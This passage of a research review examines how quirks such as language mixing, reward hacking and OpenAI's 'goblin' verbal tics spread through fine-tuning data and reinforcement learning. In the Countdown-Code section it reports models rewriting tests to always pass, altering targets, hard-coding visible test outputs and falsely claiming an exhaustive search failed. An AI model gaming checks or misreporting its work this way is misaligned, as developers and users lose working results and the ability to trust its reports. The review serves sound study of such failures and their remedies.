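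Some of Dev2's habits passed through the filters because nobody objected to them. The word "wait", which the model used when it stopped to reconsider, was almost absent early in R1-Zero's RL run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. It appears several times in both of the reasoning examples that DeepSeek printed from the large fine-tuning set, a minimisation problem and a simple programming exercise. "Wait" arose in the same way as sudden changes of language and would count as a quirk if users disliked it as much, but DeepSeek describes it as a sign that the model had learned to reflect.

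The paper doesn't report what share of Dev2's answers mixed languages, or how many of those the filter removed or missed. DeepSeek also didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on the unfiltered answers.

### The second round of RL

The reward in the last stage combined correctness and format on reasoning tasks, scores from reward models on general tasks, and, again, the language reward. The team lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher settings produced incoherent text at this stage. It also reports that chains of thought often mixed languages, especially when the training questions were in more than one language. It is unclear from the passage whether the mixing persisted despite the language reward or was the team's reason for keeping it. Persistent mixing would be hard to reconcile with the stable results on the 7-billion-parameter model.

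This stage was also where the model could exploit the helpfulness reward, although the team had taken some care in building the reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers to the same question four times, in random order, and the team kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The team kept winning and losing answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. It also scored only the final summary, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

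Those precautions dealt with biases the team already knew about. RL reinforces whatever else raises the score, and V3's own preferences would be an obvious source of other biases because they supplied the training labels. The last stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6 percent. A language model judges that test as well, so a model that had learned to produce what such judges prefer would do well on it. Votes by human users on Chatbot Arena are better evidence that much of the gain was real. A week after release, R1 shared first place in the site's ranking when it was corrected for style.

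DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller distilled models on the 800,000 examples, which came from the checkpoint before training with the helpfulness reward, the least reliable of the rewards. Any exploit R1 learned from that reward therefore did not pass to the distilled models.

### Whether mixing passed through the data

Dev2 mixed languages, and the team removed mixed text from its answers, but the next round of RL produced mixing again. The filter may have missed enough examples for Dev3 to learn the habit. Alternatively, RL may have re-created it, because V3-Base can reason in both Chinese and English and a correctness check does not favour staying with one.

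There is good evidence that RL can cause language mixing without training on an earlier model's answers. R1-Zero began to mix languages with no fine-tuning before its RL run. *MiMo* (2025) reports the same for a 7-billion-parameter base model that Xiaomi had pretrained itself, and its developers responded by adding a penalty for mixing. The *Magistral* team saw English, Chinese and Russian words together when it ran RL on mathematics and code without a language rule. The team reports that the text was coherent but that users would not want it.

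Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured language mixing during a single RL run. They tested saved checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, which other researchers had trained further with RL, on English mathematics problems. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25 percent at the start to 66 percent after 400 steps, 86 percent after 1,200 and 100 percent after 1,800.

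Li and colleagues also compared the scores of mixed and single-language answers. At the start, mixed answers averaged 0.438 and single-language answers 0.281. If we treat these averages as pass rates, mixed answers were about 1.6 times as likely to pass, and rejection sampling from that model would have raised their share from 25 to about 34 percent before any further RL. The ratio stayed between about 1.4 and 1.6 at the next three checkpoints, then fell to 0.9 at step 1,200, where the few remaining single-language answers scored higher. They say that mixed answers consistently scored higher, but their figures for that step contradict this.

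Every percentage in the series is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each checkpoint gave only 64 answers. At the start, only 16 of them would have mixed languages. With so few answers, the difference between 43.8 and 28.1 percent could easily be chance. The rise from 25 to 100 percent is too large to be chance, and it fits DeepSeek's result on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Evidence that the data passed on language mixing has to come from models that had SFT but no RL of their own. DeepSeek's distilled models qualify because the team fine-tuned each one on the filtered 800,000 examples and did no further training. Li and colleagues tested two of them, along with several other models, on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems.

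| Model | Last stage of training | Answers that mix languages | Switches per answer | Text in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on the 800,000 examples | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RL from human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | RL only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | second round of RL | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

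The distilled Qwen model mixed languages in more of its answers than the base model it came from, but the share of its text in the other language was only a sixth as large. It also wrote about twice as many tokens per answer, which gave it more chances to switch. These figures could be explained by a filter that removed long foreign passages but let isolated words through, or equally well by the model keeping some of its original habit and writing more.

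R1-Zero and R1 differ in a similar way. When R1-Zero mixed languages, it switched about twice per answer on average, but those few switches covered a comparatively large amount of text. R1 switched about 16 times per mixed answer and used less foreign text overall. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a reward based on the share of words in the right language, because a page of English in a Chinese answer lowers the score a lot and a single English term barely lowers it.

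These comparisons have a serious problem, though, because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token. They note that this may be why R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1 in their test, contrary to DeepSeek's description. DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for long reasoning because it causes repetition and makes results vary widely between checkpoints. A few answers that kept repeating bilingual text could account for much of R1's average of 4.39 switches.

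Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, used the recommended sampling settings and more languages. They gave models knights-and-knaves puzzles in six languages, identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated an entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread over several. In all three pairs, the distilled model had a higher average entropy than the model it came from (0.18 against 0.10, 0.26 against 0.17 and 0.23 against 0.07).

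Most of the increase came from questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese. On Chinese questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model mixed languages less after distillation (0.09, down from 0.26). This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because the measure works line by line and would miss most of the single English words they counted.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the distillation data was mostly English and Chinese, and that the models learned to rely on those languages whatever language the question was in. *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that its mathematics and general data were mainly in the two languages. If the explanation is right, models can learn to mix languages even when every training example is consistent, with the question and reasoning both in English or both in Chinese. A filter that checks one example at a time would therefore find nothing to remove.

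Fine-tuning data doesn't always determine the language a model reasons in either. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to reason in Japanese. The researchers first fine-tuned on reasoning that another model had translated into Japanese, deliberately stopping early, and then ran RL. One model was still reasoning in English after about 15,000 steps, except where a task explicitly asked for Japanese. A model from the Swallow family, which had received extra pretraining on Japanese text, reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps. The researchers concluded that the extra pretraining and a reward for Japanese were both necessary. In this case, the base model's strongest language had more influence than the Japanese examples, though the fine-tuning was light and more of it might have had a longer-lasting effect.

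Re-creation by RL is the better-supported explanation for R1's language mixing. Several teams have seen it happen, and DeepSeek's ablation shows it happening even when RL starts from cleaned data. Transmission through Dev2's answers is plausible, given how much else Dev3 learned from them, but nobody has measured it. A test would fine-tune two copies of V3-Base on Dev2's correct answers, one with the language filter and one without, and count mixed answers before and after the next round of RL. If the two copies differed after fine-tuning and then converged during RL, the filter would have mattered little to the finished model. At R1's scale, the experiment would cost far more than a typical academic group could afford, but it should be feasible with a small model.

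### Whether mixing is a defect

The clearest reason to filter out mixed-language text is readability. DeepSeek describes such text as hard to follow and less satisfying for users. The evidence is divided on whether mixing languages also makes the model's reasoning less accurate. Xie and colleagues found that mixed-language answers scored lower on their logic puzzles, but DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered coding performance.

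Li and colleagues looked for a causal effect using QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model that mixed languages in 77 percent of its answers to Chinese problems. Some of the switches look sensible, such as writing the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is a single token with one mathematical meaning, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined". Other switches introduced English theorem names or stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes the model switched entirely to another language when it got stuck, and it usually still failed to solve the problem.

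Li and colleagues then blocked all English words while the model answered the Chinese problems. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 91 percent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. The researchers suggest that it reasons better in Chinese on such problems but keeps switching to English out of habit.

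Blocking words is a crude intervention, as they acknowledge. A model that would write "undefined" next has to continue with its second choice, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that disruption rather than from the lack of English. Their other data are less favourable to mixing. To train a small classifier, they collected about 12,000 positions in answers to the 500 problems, some where the model had switched languages by itself and some where they forced a switch. They compared the outcome with and without each switch, and most switches did not change whether the answer was correct. When they used the classifier to allow only the switches it predicted would help, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 on the exam problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 over five random splits of the data.

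Wang and colleagues restricted distilled R1 models to particular scripts instead of particular languages. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, forcing the models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters greatly improved accuracy, by 44 to 115 percent for Hindi in Latin script. Reasoning in the question's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese questions, keeping to the native script made little difference compared with no restriction. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one.

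In these puzzles, mixing helped because it let the model switch from a weaker language to one it had seen a lot of. If mixing itself helped, two scripts should have beaten one in that last comparison. A bilingual model answering a Chinese question has less to gain from switching, since it is already reasoning in a language it knows well. This would explain why restricting the model to Chinese did not hurt performance here, although the models and problems also differed from those of Li and colleagues.

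Wang and colleagues also examined which word each layer of the models would predict if it were the last. For Hindi questions, the intermediate layers were more likely to predict Latin script, and Hindi characters appeared only near the final layer. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in those layers and in the written reasoning. The correlations between the two range from 0.72 to 0.996, but each is based on seven levels of difficulty, and two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

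Later research has shifted from whether models should mix languages to how they should do it. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) collected 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models in 18 languages, then fine-tuned three models in 120 ways to change how they switch. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mainly in English, switches that preserved meaning, and a more even balance of languages. Wrong answers were associated with dense switching, which may be a symptom of a model in difficulty rather than a cause of errors, like the switches Li and colleagues saw when their model got stuck. But the paper treats some mixing as a skill worth teaching, so such mixing doesn't fit the usual idea of a quirk as something nobody wanted.

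Language mixing is sometimes useful, which makes it harder to remove cleanly from fine-tuning data than a habit that is always useless. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that mixing increases with difficulty, so a rule that deletes every mixed chain of thought will delete a larger share of the correct answers to hard problems than to easy ones. Correct answers to hard problems are already scarce. DeepSeek could have translated the mixed answers in its large set, as it had done for the cold start, but that would have meant rewriting and checking a hundred times as much text. It has not published how the filter changed the difficulty of the remaining examples.

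## How a few exploits in fine-tuning data return under reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues compared RL results with and without an exploit in the fine-tuning data, a comparison DeepSeek did not publish for language mixing. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,600 worked puzzles, about 190 of which were hacks, and then ran RL. The model ended up cheating on 96 percent of test puzzles. When they removed the hacks and repeated the training, it hardly cheated at all.

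### The puzzles and the fine-tuning data

Each puzzle in Countdown-Code gives a few numbers and a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, and the model has to reach the target by combining the numbers with ordinary arithmetic. The model returns both the solution file and the test file, and the proxy reward comes from running the returned test. The model can cheat by rewriting the test or, because the solution file also contains the numbers and the target, by changing the target to a number it can reach. According to the prompt, the model earns reward only if the test passes and the format is right. The prompt does not forbid editing the test.

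o4-mini attempted about 16,000 puzzles, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 transcripts that earned the proxy reward as fine-tuning data. About 1.2 percent of these were hacks. Roughly 97 percent of all transcripts passed the filter, so honest attempts passed almost as often as hacks and the filter barely changed the share of hacks (the selection factor was close to 1). The 1.2 percent is therefore about the rate at which o4-mini cheated, unprompted, on puzzles it could nearly always solve. If the teacher had solved fewer puzzles, hacks would probably have made up a larger share of the kept transcripts.

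They then fine-tuned smaller models on five passes through this set and ran RL on 4,000 new puzzles, with eight attempts each time a puzzle came up. The RL reward combined the proxy reward with a reward for correct formatting. They used the true reward only to measure cheating.

### Eight models with and without the fine-tuning

Khalifa and colleagues first ran RL on eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters without any SFT beforehand. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six could have used the loophole throughout but got better at the puzzles instead.

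The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the o4-mini transcripts and repeated the RL. Right after SFT, the models' hacking rates were still close to zero, so a developer who checked them then would have missed the problem. Within about 100 steps of RL, several had begun to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had the highest rates, peaking at 80 to 90 percent during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3 percent of puzzles when it always chose its most probable next token and 85.0 percent under random sampling.

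The other models were much less affected. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero for the whole run. A contamination share of 1.2 percent therefore severely affected two of the six models. Both were among the larger ones, but size may not explain the difference, because the researchers also trained the two size groups differently. They updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but only small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA) in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones.

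In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as hacking rose. These models had been solving some puzzles honestly and stopped doing so.

Removing the 190 hacks from the fine-tuning data gave the best evidence that they caused hacking to return. When Khalifa and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and kept the RL the same, hacking stayed near zero to the end, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried on that model.

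### How much contamination the models needed

To test whether the smaller models had resisted only because they saw too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. They tested three models of 3 billion parameters, and all three began hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent at all three shares. With 5 percent hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent. With 10 or 20 percent hacks, both levelled off at 45 to 52 percent.

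The result for Llama-3.2-3B is striking because 5 percent of 2,000 examples is only 100 hacks. When the same model was trained on the full set, which contained about 190, it hacked less than 20 percent of the time, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than the number. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough whatever the size of the dataset. But the 2,000-example sets also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model had less practice at solving puzzles properly when RL began, which could explain some of the difference. The two higher shares require 200 and 400 hacks, more than the filtered data contained, so the researchers must have repeated some or generated more.

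All of these sets contained hacks, which makes the Qwen2.5-3B result hard to interpret. The model hacked about 60 percent of the time after RL with no SFT, compared with about 19 percent after SFT on data that was 5 percent hacks. The honest examples seem to have reduced hacking more than the 100 hacks increased it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, reused the puzzles and the same Qwen2.5-3B model, with hacks in 10 percent of the o4-mini demonstrations. They instructed the model to return the test file unchanged, which removes the ambiguity in the original prompt. SFT alone again produced little hacking, but RL then raised the rate above 96 percent. Khalifa and colleagues found about half that rate with the same share of hacked demonstrations, so the final rate depends on other details of training.

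### The exploit that the models copied

Fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B hacked after SFT and RL, it changed the test file in essentially every case, usually so that the test always returned "True". Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through RL alone, never changed the test file and instead always changed the target to match an expression it had computed.

Both models attempted the puzzle of making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 3B model tried a few sums, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 makes 175, and replaced the target with 175. The 7B model wrote that an exhaustive search had found no solution, although it had tried only a few combinations, and overrode the test. The puzzle does have a solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

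The 7B model's reasoning for this answer used short headings like those in o4-mini's reasoning summaries, so it had picked up the teacher's writing style along with the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a particular method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. That is plausible, but the two models differ in size as well as training. A cleaner test would compare the exploits that the same model learns under each kind of training.

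### Why RL brings back a rare behaviour

RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces. A batch of 32 Countdown-Code puzzles with eight attempts each gives 256 attempts per step. If the fine-tuned model cheats in 1.2 percent of its attempts, the same share as in its training data, about three attempts per step will contain the exploit. If a model without that fine-tuning cheated once in a million attempts, a full run of 160,000 attempts would have only about a 15 percent chance of including at least one hack, and one hack may not be enough for RL to make cheating more common.

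SFT closes this gap by teaching the model the whole sequence, from giving up on the sum to rewriting the test, so the model doesn't have to find it by chance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also contrasts direct teaching by demonstration with the sparse feedback of RL. It attributes the success of one remedy, discouraging a hack in advance, to RL having fewer chances to sample and reinforce the hack.

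Once a hack appears, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the results of the other attempts at the same puzzle. If one attempt in eight is a hack and the other seven fail, the hack gets a weight of +0.875, but if six of the other seven solve the puzzle, it gets only +0.125. The exploit therefore grows fastest on puzzles the model can't yet solve.

A simplified model of RL shows how these two effects combine. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that depends only on its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If hacks always pass and honest attempts pass at a rate s, each step multiplies the odds of a hack by roughly e^(η(1 − s)), where η is the step size. For hacks to become half of all answers, their odds must grow about 80-fold if they start at 1.2 percent, but a million-fold if they start at one in a million. If s stays constant,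 the first takes about a third as many steps as the second. Growth slows as s rises, so a model that quickly learns to solve the puzzles may finish training with the exploit still rare. This could be why models fine-tuned on the same contaminated data ended up with such different rates of hacking.

### Hacking without contaminated data

Two of the eight models in Countdown-Code learned to hack without seeing any examples, so contaminated SFT data isn't the only source. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the same in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They used RL to train the models on LeetCode problems of medium and high difficulty, in a setup where the models could rewrite the test function. Many attempts did so from the first step of training, though nobody had prompted the models to. Pretraining or earlier instruction training had evidently made rewriting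 the tests probable enough to be sampled.

The early rewrites mostly failed because they still contained real test cases, which the models' own programs could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models went back to attempting honest solutions. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Both models showed this pattern in all five random seeds. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 percent of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9 percent. In Countdown-Code, Llama-3.2-3B had not learned to hack through RL alone.

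Wu and Tang attributed the return to hacking to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. They also capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Both models began to hack successfully sooner when the cap was lower. This fits the simplified model, in which exploits spread faster when honest attempts pass less often.

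The starting rate of hacking is also a poor predictor of when hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 RL runs of small Qwen models on LeetCode problems and recorded when hacks first made up half of the attempts. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when they had more attempts per problem, probably because rare hacks had more chances to appear. They also reached it sooner when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems, on which honest success is rare, until later in training, when the model has already found the hacks.

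Repeated runs with identical settings also reached the halfway point at different times. Khalifa and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the differences among their models may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the contrast between 96 percent and almost none in Qwen2.5-7B.

### How an exploit spreads to puzzles the model can solve

The simplified model of RL doesn't explain the fall in true reward. In that model, a correct answer and a hack both score 1, so their relative odds never change and correct answers can only become more common. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B solved fewer puzzles honestly as they hacked more. This is most likely because a language model uses the same weights for every puzzle, so reinforcing a hack on a hard puzzle also makes it more likely on an easy one.

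*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolates this effect in a transformer with only about 100,000 parameters. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each. The experiment varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before RL, wrong answers made up 12.8 percent of what the checker accepted. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, RL cut this share to 2.5 percent, because the problems that rejected a given wrong answer pushed its probability down everywhere. When every problem had the same one, the share ended at 16 percent on average, ranging from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs. With a larger learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by about 60 points on average. The difference between shared and distinct wrong answers disappeared when each problem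 had its own copy of the network.

They also derive an approximate condition for when RL makes a wrong answer more common. The model gives the answer some probability on each problem, and the checker accepts it on some of those problems. If the accepted share of the total probability exceeds the model's overall pass rate, RL tends to make the answer more likely. Overriding the test file passes on every Countdown-Code puzzle, so its share is 1 and it meets the condition whenever the pass rate is below 1. A program with a bug that one problem's tests happen to miss would fail on most other problems, so RL should make it rarer.

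Li and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies disagree about whether RL amplifies cheating or leaves it unchanged. They cite Zhang's comparison of leaky and repaired test suites, in which RL-trained models produced the same wrong programs as their base models. The gaps in those suites differed from task to task. Nobody has measured the fraction in Countdown-Code or in Zhang's experiments, so the explanation is untested at realistic scale. One result in *SimHack* does fit it. On problems with visible example tests, ordinary faulty programs that passed were common at first and hard-coded answers were rare, but the hard-coded answers, which work on any problem whose tests the model can see, came to dominate.

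### Transfer to other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether cheating learned on the puzzles carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. The models saw up to three test cases per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests relied on cheating, such as copying the expected outputs into the code.

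Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After SFT and RL, it cheated in 41 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3 percent after SFT and reached 17 percent after RL. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models ended with rates between 10 and 14 percent.

The models had learned to override tests, but on HumanEval they mostly hard-coded answers to the visible tests. When asked for a number's largest divisor other than itself, Qwen2.5-7B returned 1 for every input because both visible tests expected 1. It wrote in a code comment that this was to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues take the change of method as a sign that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy reward.

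The measurement may overstate the increase. If training on puzzles weakened a model's ordinary programming, fewer of its honest solutions would pass, and cheating would make up a larger share of passing solutions even if the model cheated no more often. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators (kappa 0.60 to 0.81). The problems also used the same two-file format as the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues report no HumanEval result for the model trained on clean data, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the 190 hacks.

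### Remedies and the knowledge they require

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, all of which brought hacking below 20 percent.

| Remedy | True reward | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks before SFT | about 0.78, the best | the true result of each example, once |
| Penalising hacks during RL | recovers and keeps rising | whether an attempt altered the files, for every attempt |
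| Mild warning in the prompt | about 0.4 | a description of the exploit |
| Strict warning in the prompt | falls to zero | a description of the exploit |
| Inviting the hack during training | falls early, partly recovers | a description of the exploit |

The last method, inoculation prompting, adds a note to the training prompt that points out the loophole. The model hacks almost every puzzle with the note and almost none once the researchers remove it. It therefore seems to learn to associate cheating with the note, and anyone who adds a similar note can bring the cheating back.

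With a penalty p, a hack scored 1 − p, a correct answer 1 and a failure 0. The researchers tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and larger ones worked better. Even with the largest penalty, a hack scores 0.25, so RL keeps reinforcing it on any puzzle where every honest attempt fails. RL discourages the hack only when the group's average score exceeds the hack's score, which is 0.25 with the largest penalty and 0.75 with the smallest. The penalty also reduced cheating elsewhere, from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode.

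Every hack in Countdown-Code alters a file, so developers can detect and penalise hacks by comparing the files with the originals, without knowing the solution to the puzzle. The same comparison would have found the 190 hacks in the fine-tuning data. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the data where developers can verify it once, and penalising hacks during RL otherwise. Scoring every RL attempt by its true reward would remove the incentive to hack, but it requires an exact check on every attempt, which is seldom possible in realistic tasks.

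When no exact detector exists, developers can use a language model to look for cheating. Wu and Tang had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each attempt exploited the evaluator, and they penalised the attempts it flagged. Hacking fell from 99.9 to 31.6 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 23.6 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Their own method reduces the reward for attempts whose internal activations resemble those the model produces when reading sentences about taking shortcuts. With this method, hacking fell to 24.9 and 15.1 percent. Both methods left far more hacking than removing the contaminated examples did in Countdown-Code, though Wu and Tang's models had no contaminated examples to remove.

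Keeping a model close to its fine-tuned starting point does not help either. Damani and colleagues penalized departures from that model's next-token probabilities, but hacking stayed above 96 percent at every penalty strength they tried. They explain that a hacked answer can reuse most of an honest answer's wording and code, so it counts as a small departure.

Damani and colleagues had more success with a second model, trained alongside the first to distinguish the first model's answers from the o4-mini demonstrations. A passing answer earned more reward the more it resembled a demonstration. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1 percent, while true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. They suspect that once hacks became common in the first model's output, the second model learned to treat them as a sign of machine-written answers. The method doesn't require knowing the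 true result, but it relies on honest demonstrations greatly outnumbering hacked ones. If the demonstrations came from a checkpoint that already cheated most of the time, the same reward would favour cheating.

### How far the result extends to recycled RL outputs

Khalifa and colleagues studied one cycle of SFT and RL, with demonstrations from a stronger model made by another company. If developers instead recycle outputs from a checkpoint of their own that has learned an exploit, far more than 1.2 percent of those outputs could be hacks, and the text would probably be easier for the new model to imitate. Both differences suggest a larger effect than in Countdown-Code, and repeated cycles could add to it, but the experiment did not test recycled outputs or repeated cycles.

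The exploits in Countdown-Code are also unusually easy to see. The model rewrites a short file in a single answer and often states its plan in its reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues note that their results don't cover cheating that a model hides or spreads over many steps. Such exploits would be harder to remove from the data, but they might also be harder to learn from a few examples, since the model would have to reproduce a longer and less uniform sequence of actions.

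The clean-data control covers one model, one task and one teacher, o4-mini, which cheated on roughly one puzzle in 80. Removing the hacks therefore left transcripts from a model that almost always solved the puzzles properly. Transcripts from a checkpoint that cheats on most puzzles could still carry some of that tendency after a filter has removed every hack.

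## How OpenAI's creature metaphors spread across model versions

The Countdown-Code experiments covered one cycle of fine-tuning and RL on small models. OpenAI traced goblin metaphors through several releases of a commercial product and identified the reuse of model outputs as one of the ways the habit grew. The figures come only from OpenAI and are mostly percentages without the underlying counts, so outsiders can't check them.

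### From GPT-5.1 to the Nerdy reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its output for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the text needs to communicate at that point. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to add both words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find these increases alarming, and a word can still be rare after its use nearly triples.

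A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. The investigators found that the creature mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) described a wise, playful mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. They mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

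A prompt that asks for playfulness will produce some playful words even if training didn't encourage them. But mentions of creatures had been rising from release to release, so the team also looked at the rewards. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare RL outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

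That figure is the share of datasets in which outputs with creature words had an advantage, and OpenAI does not say how large the advantage was. The comparison also can't separate a preference for the words from a preference for the kind of answer that tends to contain them. Either preference would make goblins more common under RL. Scoring the same answer with the goblin and with a different metaphor would better separate the two.

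An older case of overused words has a similar suspected cause. According to Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward found 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models suggested that training on human preferences may have contributed, but the mechanism is still unsettled.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, the team tracked goblin and gremlin mentions during training, with and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

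The same relative increase can be much larger in absolute terms for one group of answers than for another. Suppose goblins appear in 4 percent of Nerdy answers and 0.05 percent of all others. These rates are invented but roughly fit the traffic figures. If training doubles both, goblins would appear in 8 percent of Nerdy answers and 0.1 percent of the others. Most people would not notice the second change, but the other answers are 39 times as numerous, so they would supply about a third of all goblin mentions.

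Training could have produced equal relative growth by raising the model's general tendency to choose the word by a fixed amount. A language model converts a score for each possible next token into a probability, and adding the same amount to one token's score in every context multiplies its odds by the same factor. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

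### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI then describes how the habit could feed on itself:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the model's RL outputs.
4. Developers use some of those outputs for SFT.
5. The model becomes more comfortable producing the word.

The fourth step is the recycling described in earlier sections, which can keep the habit going after developers remove the reward. OpenAI says reused outputs could also reinforce a tic through preference data, in which people or models mark one of two answers as better.

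OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The range of creatures suggests that the models had learned a type of metaphor and not just two words, which makes the habit harder to remove with a word filter.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in production, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first produced it.

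### The fixes and their timing

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist asked the model for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

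OpenAI's remedy for GPT-5.5 in Codex was a prompt instruction that bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the ban was in a file OpenAI had put on GitHub with the open-source version of Codex. Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the ban.

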